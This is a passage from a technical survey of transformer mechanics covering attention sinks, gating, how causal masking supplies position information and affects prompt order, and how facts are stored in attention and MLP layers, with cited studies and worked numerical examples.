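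Guo and colleagues instead ask how sinks form during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, but after "t", "e" or a space, the model has to copy the character that came before that trigger. Switching off the MLP ruined the ordinary predictions, while switching off the attention head ruined the copying. The head was therefore useful only at the trigger characters, and elsewhere it attended to BOS.

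They explain this by a feedback loop. If BOS has a small value, attending to it barely changes the output, so training raises its attention score. As BOS gets more attention, its value affects the output more, so training shrinks the value further. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in checkpoints of OLMo-7B. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to more than 90%, while their values shrank. OLMo has no BOS token, so a sink doesn't have to be a special token.

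In their simplified model of this process, the loss also has minima without a sink, because the value of BOS can cancel the contributions of the other tokens. This cancellation works only because the analysis treats each character's count as the same at every position. In Ran-Milo's task the content is random, so no fixed value can cancel it. The feedback loop may therefore explain why training produces a sink even when another solution exists. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) still describes the mechanism that shrinks the values as unclear.

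A head can also use a sink to add one token's value to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They found both idle and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting an idle sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution also disrupted them. These results come from image models without a causal mask, so they do not show how common broadcasting is in language models.

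### Letting a head switch off

If sinks form because a softmax head has no other way to write nothing, then giving it another way should reduce them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output by a gate:

$$h_i'=h_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g),$$

where $h_i$ is the weighted sum of values before the output matrix $W_O$ and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, so the head can attend anywhere and still write almost nothing. They trained language models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens.

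| Gate | Attention on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every channel | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One gate for the whole head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only when the gate can close and depends on the reading token. If the gate never falls below 0.5, the sink stays nearly as strong as it is without a gate. This supports the idea that many sinks serve to switch heads off.

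However, the ability to close accounts for only part of the lower perplexity, since the gate that cannot close still achieves almost half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which otherwise amount to a single linear map. The gate thus gives a head two abilities that an MLP has, outputting nothing and applying a nonlinear step. Extra parameters alone do not account for the improvement. Adding 16 heads per layer, which takes as many parameters as the gate for every channel, lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

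They also trained smaller models on 3.5 trillion tokens and tested them on RULER, a benchmark for long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in training, the gate made hardly any difference (79.8 with it, 79.5 without). After they adapted the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest, but do not prove, that sinks adapt poorly to the altered position encoding.

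Fesser and colleagues found that gates in vision transformers removed the idle sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks. A gate lets a head write nothing without a sink, but it doesn't give the head another way to send one vector to every position.

Replacing softmax also removes the constraint. Guo and colleagues found no sink when they used ReLU attention on their character task, and they cite an experiment in which sigmoid attention prevented sinks in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) reports that properly normalised sigmoid attention matches softmax on language, images and speech, with a 17% faster implementation. In *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama 2-type model did at least as well with sigmoid as with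 softmax on most benchmarks. However, the earlier comparisons showed that sigmoid attention can lose accuracy on long texts if its weights don't sum to one.

A smaller change keeps softmax but adds a term to its denominator:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score for position $j$ and $b$ is a number that each head learns. If $b=5$ and the head can read three tokens that all score 0, they share only 2% of the weight. If one of them scores 10 instead, it gets 99%. The extra term acts as a sink with a value of exactly zero, but it does not take up a position in the text.

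*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller, who used a fixed constant, and credits OpenAI's gpt-oss models with making the term learnable. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight and have 117 and 21 billion parameters (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). MiMo-V2-Flash, a later open-weight model, uses the same design. Many of its layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens, so the first token soon falls outside that window and can no longer serve as a sink. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that with the learned term, such models matched or beat models in which every layer attends to the whole text.

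The learned term doesn't always replace the first token as the attention sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so the final design omits the term. Heads that kept the first token as their sink may have been using it for something else, but the experiment did not test this.

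### What attention weights show about location

Attention sinks make a large attention weight poor evidence that a head is moving information. The table shows a head that can attend to BOS and two other tokens, A and B. After the output matrix is applied, A has value $(2,0)$ and B has value $(0,1)$.

| Head | Weights on BOS, A and B | Value of BOS | What the head writes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
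| Idle | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | (0.01, 0) | (0.13, 0.04) | 0.14 |
| Active | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (0.01, 0) | (1.80, 0.05) | 1.80 |
| Broadcasting | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | (1, 1) | (1.02, 0.94) | 1.39 |

The idle and broadcasting heads have the same attention weights, but the broadcasting head writes about ten times as much. In the idle head, BOS gets 90% of the weight but supplies only 7% of the output's first coordinate. Most of the idle head's small output comes from A, which gets 6% of the weight.

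Fesser and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head writes a vector no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the sink's value is no longer than

$$\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

A head that attends strongly to a sink with a large value therefore writes something substantial. Researchers can use the size of that value to tell idle heads from broadcasting ones without changing the model.

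The length of the output is still only a rough guide to its importance, because a short vector can affect later layers more than a long one. Switching the head off and measuring the change in the model's predictions is a more direct test, but the result depends on the text. Someone who tested the Llama 2 head only on Wikipedia would conclude that it was unimportant.

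## Knowing position and order under a causal mask

Under the causal mask, every position can read the first token, every position but the first can read the second, and so on. A transformer can use this asymmetry to work out the order of its input. The first token also makes a convenient attention sink, partly because every position can read it.

A head with no mask and no information about position writes a weighted sum over all the tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The head therefore writes the same vector at the full stop in "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", so the MLP and every later layer also receive the same input there. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states the general result that such a transformer accepts either every reordering of a text or none. The models in the histogram task worked this way, which did no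 harm because counts do not depend on order.

With the causal mask, "bites" can attend to "dog" in "dog bites man." and to "man" in "man bites dog." In the first layer, the full stop attends to the same four tokens in both sentences. By the second layer, the vector at "bites" differs between them, so attention from the full stop can distinguish the two sentences.

An MLP can use only the position information in its input vector. Most models supply position explicitly. Learned and sinusoidal encodings add a vector for each position to the residual stream, where an MLP can read it directly. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. RoPE, used in Llama-type models, rotates queries and keys so that the scores also depend on that distance. With ALiBi or RoPE, an MLP gets position information only from what attention has written to the residual stream.

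### Counting the visible tokens

Suppose the first token has a 1 in a marker channel, all other tokens have a 0 there, and a head gives every visible token the same score. At position $i$ the first token gets a weight of $1/i$, so the head writes $1/i$, which is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.20 at position 5. The next MLP can convert these numbers back into 4 and 5. This is the counting method from the histogram task with every token treated as a match.

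Late positions, like high counts, are hard to separate. The values for positions 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that weights must therefore grow rapidly to separate nearby positions late in a text, which makes this code weaker than ordinary position vectors.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with suitable weights, the first layer can recover absolute positions without any positional encoding, and later layers can use them to make attention depend on distance. For example, if the residual stream holds the position and a constant 1, position $n$ can form the query $(n,1)$ and position $m$ the key $(-1,m)$. Their dot product is $m-n$, so the score falls by 1 for every step of distance, a linear penalty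 like ALiBi's.

The method fails if no token differs from the others. In a text that repeats one word, every position has the same value vector $v$. Softmax weights sum to one, so

$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v=v$$

at every position, whatever the scores. The MLP receives identical inputs, the next layer starts from identical vectors, and extra layers do not help. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *StableMask*, note that ALiBi and RoPE fail in the same way, because they change only the scores. On tasks that required absolute positions in constant sequences, models with only relative encodings did poorly.

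Their remedy gives each position dummy scores in place of the future tokens it cannot attend to, and discards the weight that goes to them. If the training length is four and all scores, including the dummy ones, are zero, the weights on visible tokens sum to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at the four positions. The head's output is $v$ scaled by this sum, which reveals the position. The learned score that gpt-oss adds to the softmax denominator would also work here. If that score and all the others are zero, the visible tokens at position $i$ share $i/(i+1)$ of the weight. The failure therefore comes from softmax's fixed sum rather than from the mask, and a BOS token also prevents it.

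### Language models trained without position encodings

In 2022, many researchers still assumed that a transformer needed explicit position information. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* by training models with and without it. The first two columns of results are for causal language models with 247 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The last column is for a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides and has no causal mask.

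| Position encoding | WikiText-103 (perplexity) | The Pile (perplexity) | The Pile, masked model (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Causal models lost little without positional encodings, while the masked model failed. The causal model without encodings was still always slightly worse than those with them, and ALiBi's advantage over it grew from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

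Haviv and colleagues then trained a small network on each layer's vectors to predict a token's position. In the model without encodings, the predictions were no better than chance at the start. They improved over the first four layers, and by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as in the model with learned encodings. They were more accurate for tokens early in a text than for later ones, which is consistent with the shrinking difference between $1/i$ and $1/(i+1)$.

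A probe can find information that a model never uses. However, shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one raised the model's loss on that token from about 4 to about 11, so the model does depend on order. This does not show that it uses the absolute positions the probe recovered.

### Three accounts of the mechanism

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets each position estimate how many tokens precede it. The $1/i$ construction is one way to do this, but trained models may do something else.

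*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarises one alternative, which relies on variance. An average of $i$ independent vectors has $1/i$ of the variance of a single vector, so vectors at later positions tend to be shorter after attention. In an untrained network, this gives a rough measure of position without a marked token.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different signal, the similarity between neighbouring vectors. Position 5 averages the same four tokens as position 4 plus one more, whereas those four make up only a quarter of the tokens averaged at position 16. If the token vectors have equal length and are at right angles, and attention is uniform, the cosine similarity between positions $i<j$ is $\sqrt{i/j}$. This is 0.89 for positions 4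 and 5, 0.82 for positions 4 and 6, and 0.5 for positions 4 and 16.

To measure this pattern, Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector, which should happen half the time by chance. They used six-layer models on four tasks, including addition and reversing a string of digits. The token embeddings scored between 0.47 and 0.58. After one attention layer, the vectors scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in untrained models and between 0.80 and 0.95 in trained ones. Vector length did much worse in trained models, and in one example its order had reversed by the last layer. This counts against the variance account, but they claim only that a model could use similarity in principle, and they did not disrupt the pattern to see whether performance suffered. In a text of identical tokens, every similarity is 1, so this signal disappears too.

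Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask provides only a bias towards early tokens, not a position code. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched the first or the last item with equal probability. They tested each network on sequences in which both ends held the same item with different labels, and varied which label was correct. Networks with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned to favour both ends. With the mask alone, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last. They reason that if the mask could imitate any positional encoding, this network should have learned to favour both.

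The experiment shows that training does not always find a general position code, but it does not contradict Kazemnejad and colleagues' existence proof. It also left out both parts of the $1/i$ method. The sequences began with an ordinary item rather than a marked token, and the only MLP came after the last attention layer, so no later head could use a position the MLP computed.

The mask affects models with position encodings too. Attention in models that use RoPE depends on absolute position, even though RoPE is supposed to convey only distances. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) removed the mask from trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and their measure of this dependence fell to 9–35% of its original value. The effect was strongest in the first five positions, where 20–51% remained, and it was small after about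 25 tokens. This fits an explanation based on the number of terms in the softmax denominator, which grows proportionally fastest at the start of a text. The experiment only approximates the mask's contribution, since removing the mask from a model trained with one may also change its behaviour in other ways.

### How the bias towards early tokens builds up

The bias that Wu and colleagues describe grows with depth. With three tokens and uniform masked attention, each token supplies a third of the vector at position 3 after one layer. The second layer averages the three positions again, but the vectors at positions 2 and 3 already contain part of the first token. The first token's share therefore rises to $\frac13(1+\frac12+\frac13)=0.61$, and after a third layer it is 0.79. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 1 as depth grows if the weights stay bounded.

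Their theorem leaves out skip connections. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them by letting each position keep a share $1-\lambda$ of its own vector and take a share $\lambda$ from attention. The table gives the shares at position 3 in the three-token example.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
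| One layer, no skip connection | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three layers, no skip connections | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| One layer, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Three layers, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the middle token has the least influence. This resembles language models' known tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also derives this tendency from the network's architecture, in which the first token reaches the output along many paths and the last token reaches it directly through the residual stream.

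Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, with bounded weights, the first token dominates in an infinitely deep network only if the values of $\lambda$ add up to infinity, as they do for any fixed positive $\lambda$. They estimated $\lambda$ for each layer of real models and compared the predicted shares with the measured influence of each input token. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without skip connections. This is a good match for a theory that omits MLPs, and it suggests that the overall pattern of influence depends mostly on the mask, the skip connections and the position encoding. Training data also matter, since in Wu and colleagues' small networks the weakness in the middle appeared only when the answers in training had been at the two ends.

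### What a masked transformer can remember

In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) ask what information about token order a model without position encodings can keep over texts of any length. They assume fixed numerical precision and evaluate attention from left to right. For each possible query, a head then needs only two running totals, the numerator and denominator of its softmax average. Each new token updates these totals, and the text so far can affect the head's later output only through them.

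In this description, all memory of earlier tokens is in attention and the MLP adds none. What the whole model can remember depends on the kind of attention:

| Attention | What the model can track |
|---|---|
| Only the previous token | A fixed number of recent tokens |
| Softmax, ignoring weights too small to change the denominator | A checklist of what has occurred, which it cannot reset |
| Previous-token layers followed by layers of the checklist kind | A checklist of short patterns |
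| Ordinary softmax | Also values it can overwrite, such as the last number seen |

Rounding explains the difference between the checklist and ordinary softmax. It can erase a small contribution to a large denominator while the same contribution still changes the numerator, which lets later tokens overwrite earlier information.

None of these models can compute whether a text of arbitrary length has an even or odd number of tokens, however deep or wide they are. The denominator is a sum of positive numbers, so it never falls, and with limited precision it eventually stops changing. In 16-bit half precision, for example, a running total of ones stops at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. The numerator then also settles. Repeating a token eventually leaves the head's state unchanged, but tracking odd and even requires a change at every token. The $1/i$ method therefore works only up to some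 length.

Models covered by the theory provably cannot exceed the limits on memory. The claim that they can reach these limits assumes that their components can implement any mapping between their finite sets of inputs and outputs, and it does not cover training. The theory also excludes models with position encodings, in which the same token has different effects at different positions.

### Earlier vectors cannot reflect later tokens

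The mask also makes the vector at position $i$ depend only on the tokens up to $i$, whatever position encoding the model uses. In "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", the vectors at "bank" are therefore identical in every layer. The model can distinguish the two meanings of "bank" only at the last word or later.

The causal mask makes generation efficient, because the model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. It also lets the order of a prompt affect the answer. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the passage either before or after the question and its options. When the passage comes last, the vectors for the options contain no information about it.

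| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26 |
| Same, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.46 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54 |
| Same, with option vectors copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.49 |
| Same, with the options repeated at the end | 62.76 |

Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format does not seem to be the main cause. Instruction-tuned models showed nearly the same gap as their base versions, and five examples in the format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models also recalled the options about as well or better when the passage came last.

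Ok and Lee found an accuracy gap between the two prompt orders of 14.72 points in ordinary causal models, 2.30 in models that encode the prompt in both directions, and 0.02 in BERT-type models. A model that guessed in both orders would also show no gap, so the interventions are better evidence. Copying the option vectors improves accuracy because it supplies information the mask had blocked. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret because it reduced accuracy well below that of the passage-last prompt, so it probably disrupted more than the one path it was meant to test.

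The mask also does not explain why the drop in accuracy depended on which option was correct. When the passage came last, accuracy fell by 22.4 points if the right answer was A but by only 9.9 if it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the drop is smaller for D because D is nearer the passage, but all four options precede the passage, so the mask stops their tokens from attending to it.

The final position can still attend to both the passage and the options, but the model has to compare them there using option vectors computed without the passage. Writing out reasoning before answering adds more positions that can attend to both, and in Ok and Lee's tests it reduced the gap to 7.47 points.

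### Repeating the prompt

A simple way around the mask is to give the model the same text twice. Each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the words that follow that token's position in the text. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this without reasoning on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, using five standard benchmarks and two tasks of their own. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Their threshold was lenient ($p<0.1$), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, some of them losses.

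The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. The largest reported gain was on a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Because the question follows the names, the model can use it to process them only on the second reading. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit does not come from extra computation alone.

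When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt brought 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They suggest that models often restate the question at the start of their reasoning and so already repeat part of the prompt. The technique may therefore matter less for current models that reason by default.

Repeating the prompt doubles the number of stored keys and values and roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to process it. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text. In tests on three model families, it kept most of the gain with 59.4% of the storage and 79.0% of the computation that full repetition needs.

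### Letting the prompt attend in both directions

The whole prompt is available before generation starts, so a model can also drop the causal mask within the prompt and keep it for the answer. A model trained only with the causal mask has to adapt to this, and *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that a few hours of fine-tuning is enough for such a model to use two-way attention within each segment of a prompt.

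*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained models on both causal and masked prediction, so they had already used attention in both directions. Removing the causal mask within the prompt improved most of these models by more than one percentage point without further training. But two-way attention brought no overall benefit in *Project Ariadne* (2026), a model that plans chemical syntheses. In a comparison of 24-layer models, the fully causal version found the correct route more often for every type of prompt.

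*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) leaves the causal model unchanged and uses gradients to revise its earlier vectors while it processes a text. The method improved results on few-shot tasks. It needs no new parameters, but it adds a backward flow of information that an ordinary run of the model lacks.

### Position and kind of layer

In "The bank was muddy", no layer of either kind can choose the right meaning at "bank", because "muddy" comes later. At "muddy", the model can choose in at least two ways. A head can bring "bank" to that position for an MLP neuron to combine with "muddy", as in the "keep … in mind" example. Or one head can write the riverside meaning and another the financial one, with the last word determining which of them attends to "bank", much as the colour did for Haiku's "banana" heads. Both ways need token mixing, but either an MLP or attention can make the choice.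 The mask therefore restricts the position where a behaviour can occur more than the kind of layer that produces it.

Ok and Lee improved a model's answers by changing the vectors at the options. But when the passage comes after the options, the causal mask prevents an unmodified model from comparing the two at the options' positions. The improvement shows that later positions use those vectors, not that the model normally makes the comparison at the options.

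## Recalling stored facts

In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer "German" appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to produce it from its weights. To do this, the model has to bring the subject ("Angela Merkel") and the relation ("mother tongue") together at one position and map the pair to an answer it stored during training.

By the earlier proof, the first job requires attention or another token-mixing layer, unless the fact depends on a single token.

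Facts, by contrast, don't have to be stored in an MLP. Huben and Morris's method rewrites any ungated MLP as attention heads, including one that stores facts, but it needs a special mask and one head for every neuron. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that more ordinary attention heads can also store facts, often with about as many parameters as an MLP.

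### A matrix as a memory

Let $e_x$ be the vector for an input $x$, such as a country, and $u_y$ the vector for an answer $y$, such as a capital. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the simplest associative memory is the matrix

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top .$$

Each fact adds one outer product to the matrix $W$, as each token does in linear attention, but the facts come from training and $W$ stays fixed afterwards. To look up $x$, the model computes $We_x$ and chooses the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

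For example, let France be $(1,0)$, Japan $(0,1)$ and Kenya $(-0.6,-0.8)$, and let Paris be $(0,1)$, Tokyo $(1,0)$ and Nairobi $(-0.8,-0.6)$. The sum of the three outer products is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&1.64\\1.36&0.48\end{pmatrix}.$$

For France, $We_x$ is $(0.48,\,1.36)$, which gives Paris a score of 1.36, Tokyo 0.48 and Nairobi −1.2. The right capital also scores highest for Japan and Kenya. The matrix can hold three facts with two-dimensional vectors because the right answer only has to outscore the others.

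With more facts, the other terms interfere. The score of the right answer is

$$u_{f(x)}^\top We_x=1+\sum_{x'\neq x}\big(u_{f(x)}\cdot u_{f(x')}\big)\big(e_{x'}\cdot e_x\big).$$

If all the vectors are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, each dot product in the sum is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so each term is about $1/d$. The terms have random signs, so the sum of $N$ terms is about $\sqrt N/d$ in size. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the sum is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1.

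Nichani and colleagues prove that such a matrix, which has $d^2$ parameters, can store $N$ facts if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a logarithmic factor. If the embeddings had to be orthogonal, it could store only $d$ facts, because at most $d$ vectors can be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions. The proof assumes that every input has a different answer. If many inputs share an answer, their terms no longer each have two random factors, and the capacity can fall to about $d$. This affects relations such as "continent", where a few answers cover every country.

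An MLP can reduce the interference. In their construction, the first weight matrix is random and the second adds up the facts, so that the layer approximately computes

$$\sum_{x'}u_{f(x')}\,(e_{x'}\cdot e_x)^k$$

for some power $k$. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when $k=3$, while the matching term stays at 1. An MLP with $m$ neurons has $2md$ parameters and can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. In experiments that required 99% accuracy, the capacity of trained matrices and MLPs grew as these theorems predict.

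### Storing facts in value matrices or in an MLP

Nichani and colleagues combine this kind of memory with attention in a simple factual-recall task. Each text contains one subject token and one relation token at random positions among noise tokens. The text finishes with an end token, where the model must output the answer. There are $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and at most $D$ possible answers per relation, and no answer belongs to two relations. The model has one attention layer with $H$ heads of width $d_h$, followed by an MLP.

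In both constructions, the query and key matrices select the relevant tokens. Each head attends from the end token only to the subjects and relations on its own list. A list can hold roughly as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, so the model needs enough heads to cover all subjects and relations.

In the attention-only construction, the value and output matrices also store the facts. They make "France" raise the scores of all its answers, such as "Paris" and "euro", and make "capital" raise the scores of all capitals. Only "Paris" receives support from both. This works if

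$$d\ge\max(R,D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Hd_h\ge S+R,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms.

In the other construction, attention copies the subject and relation vectors, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. The MLP needs $md\ge SR$, and $m$ must be at least the largest number of facts that share an answer. The heads still need $Hd_h\ge S+R$ to find the two tokens, but $d$ only has to grow logarithmically.

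Suppose 1,000 subjects and 100 relations give 100,000 facts, with at most 100 answers per relation. The table again omits constants and logarithms, and uses $d=10$ as an example of a small vector for the MLP construction.

| | Facts in value matrices | Facts in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length $d$ | 100 | 10 |
| Total width of the heads, $Hd_h$ | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Attention parameters | 110,000 | 11,000 |
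| MLP neurons | 0 | 10,000 |
| MLP parameters | 0 | 100,000 |

The two totals are almost the same in this case, but they differ when each relation has many more possible answers. With up to 1,000 possible answers per relation, the attention-only construction would need $d=1{,}000$ and therefore 1.1 million parameters, while the MLP would still need 100,000. The attention-only count is close to the number of facts only if there are at least about as many relations as possible answers per relation.

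The assumption that relations don't share answers also matters. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. "Jack" supports both cities, and so does "born", so the two cities tie.

As in the earlier lookup with two pairs, no other scores would get all four facts right if each token contributes separately. An MLP avoids this problem because a neuron can respond to "Jack" and "born" together.

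In principle, an attention head can also avoid this problem through softmax competition. It can score "worked" so much higher than "Jack" that it writes Jack's birthplace only when "worked" is absent. The theorem doesn't cover this method, so it gives no parameter count for it.

If each of the 100,000 facts has 100 equally likely answers, the weights must hold at least 664,000 bits, whichever method and layer are used. Nichani and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which shows that the MLP construction can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

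### What small models learn

Nichani and colleagues tested the trade-off by training one-layer transformers with different proportions of attention and MLP parameters. With eight answers per relation and equal numbers of subjects and relations, the number of facts a model could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameter count.

They then fixed a set of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects and 32 relations, and varied the sizes of the two layers. Models with fewer MLP parameters could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if they had more attention parameters, and vice versa. But accuracy fell if the attention layer became too small, as expected if that layer still has to find the subject and the relation. The results suggest that a model can divide facts between the two layers, though the researchers did not examine which layer held which facts.

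Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent can also reach zero loss without an MLP, in a model with a single linear attention head. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to predict the answer from the relation alone. At that stage, a prompt for the capital of France produces some country's capital, but not necessarily Paris, which they describe as a form of hallucination. Li, Di and colleagues (*Muon Learns Facts Better*, 2026) calculate that, with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, the subject's part takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn as the relation's, or twice as long with 64 subjects and 16 relations. The Muon optimiser, which rescales each update to a weight matrix so that it has equal strength in all directions, nearly removes the delay.

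These proofs assume orthogonal embeddings, so they show that attention can learn facts but not that it learns them with as few parameters as the earlier theorems allow.

### MLP memories inside a transformer

An MLP that stores facts correctly on its own may not work after an attention layer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, point out that attention rarely gives the MLP exactly the vector it is set up to receive. Attention puts some weight on irrelevant tokens, and the resulting noise grows with the length of the text.

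In the example of the three capitals, suppose attention gives the memory a mixture of 60% France and 40% Japan. Paris still scores highest, by 1.01 to 0.94. With an even mixture, Tokyo scores highest, by 1.06 to 0.92. A usable memory therefore needs a margin between the score of the right answer and that of the next-highest answer. In the paper's experiments, MLPs that had only just begun to store every fact worked poorly inside a transformer, and accuracy rose as this margin grew.

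They construct an MLP with a larger margin:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=B\,(Ax\odot Gx).$$

In the basic version, $A$ and $G$ are random and $B$ adds up the stored facts, so the MLP compares its input with each stored key by approximately the square of their dot product. It needs on the order of $F\log F$ parameters to store $F$ facts, which is the best possible rate for parameters of fixed precision. A better version calculates $A$ and $G$ from the facts by least squares.

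Garcia and colleagues froze such MLPs, placed them in one-layer transformers and trained the rest of each model to look up facts when the text also contained irrelevant tokens. To store the same number of facts, their least-squares version needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than the MLP from Nichani and colleagues' proof, but up to three times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent.

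They also edited facts by replacing the whole MLP. They first trained a one-layer model to use a frozen MLP that stored who wrote which books. They then trained a new MLP on a revised list and inserted it without changing the rest of the model. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that covers the edited facts, the unedited ones and paraphrased questions, and the model's perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing methods they tested, scored 0.550 on the same measure.

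This shows that attention can learn to use an MLP as a replaceable store, but ordinary models may not be organised this way, since training left this model no other convenient place to store the facts. The method also requires a complete list of the facts in the MLP, which nobody has for a large language model.

Huang and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the stored facts fixed in an MLP and training only how much attention each position gives to the others. The MLP returns the third part of a fact when it receives the other two. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model must infer that the relation is nationality and then recall that Curie was Polish. It outputs the relation before the answer.

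The model learns to give equal weight to a person and the matching country, but different weights to the two pairs. If all four tokens had equal weights, their sum would be the same whether Einstein was paired with Germany or England. Training on only eight sequences was often enough to reach high accuracy, and models with trained MLPs developed a similar attention pattern. Attention may therefore have to change to handle a new way of asking for a fact, even when the stored facts stay the same.

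### Swapping and freezing components

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, let training determine where the model stored what it memorised. They trained models to predict each next bit in 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared much more often than others. Because the sequences have no structure, a model can do well only by memorising them.

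The models stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At this rate, the 100,000 facts in the earlier case would need roughly 660,000 to 1.3 million parameters, which shows how much the constants omitted from the theorems matter.

In the component-swapping experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set with above-chance accuracy.

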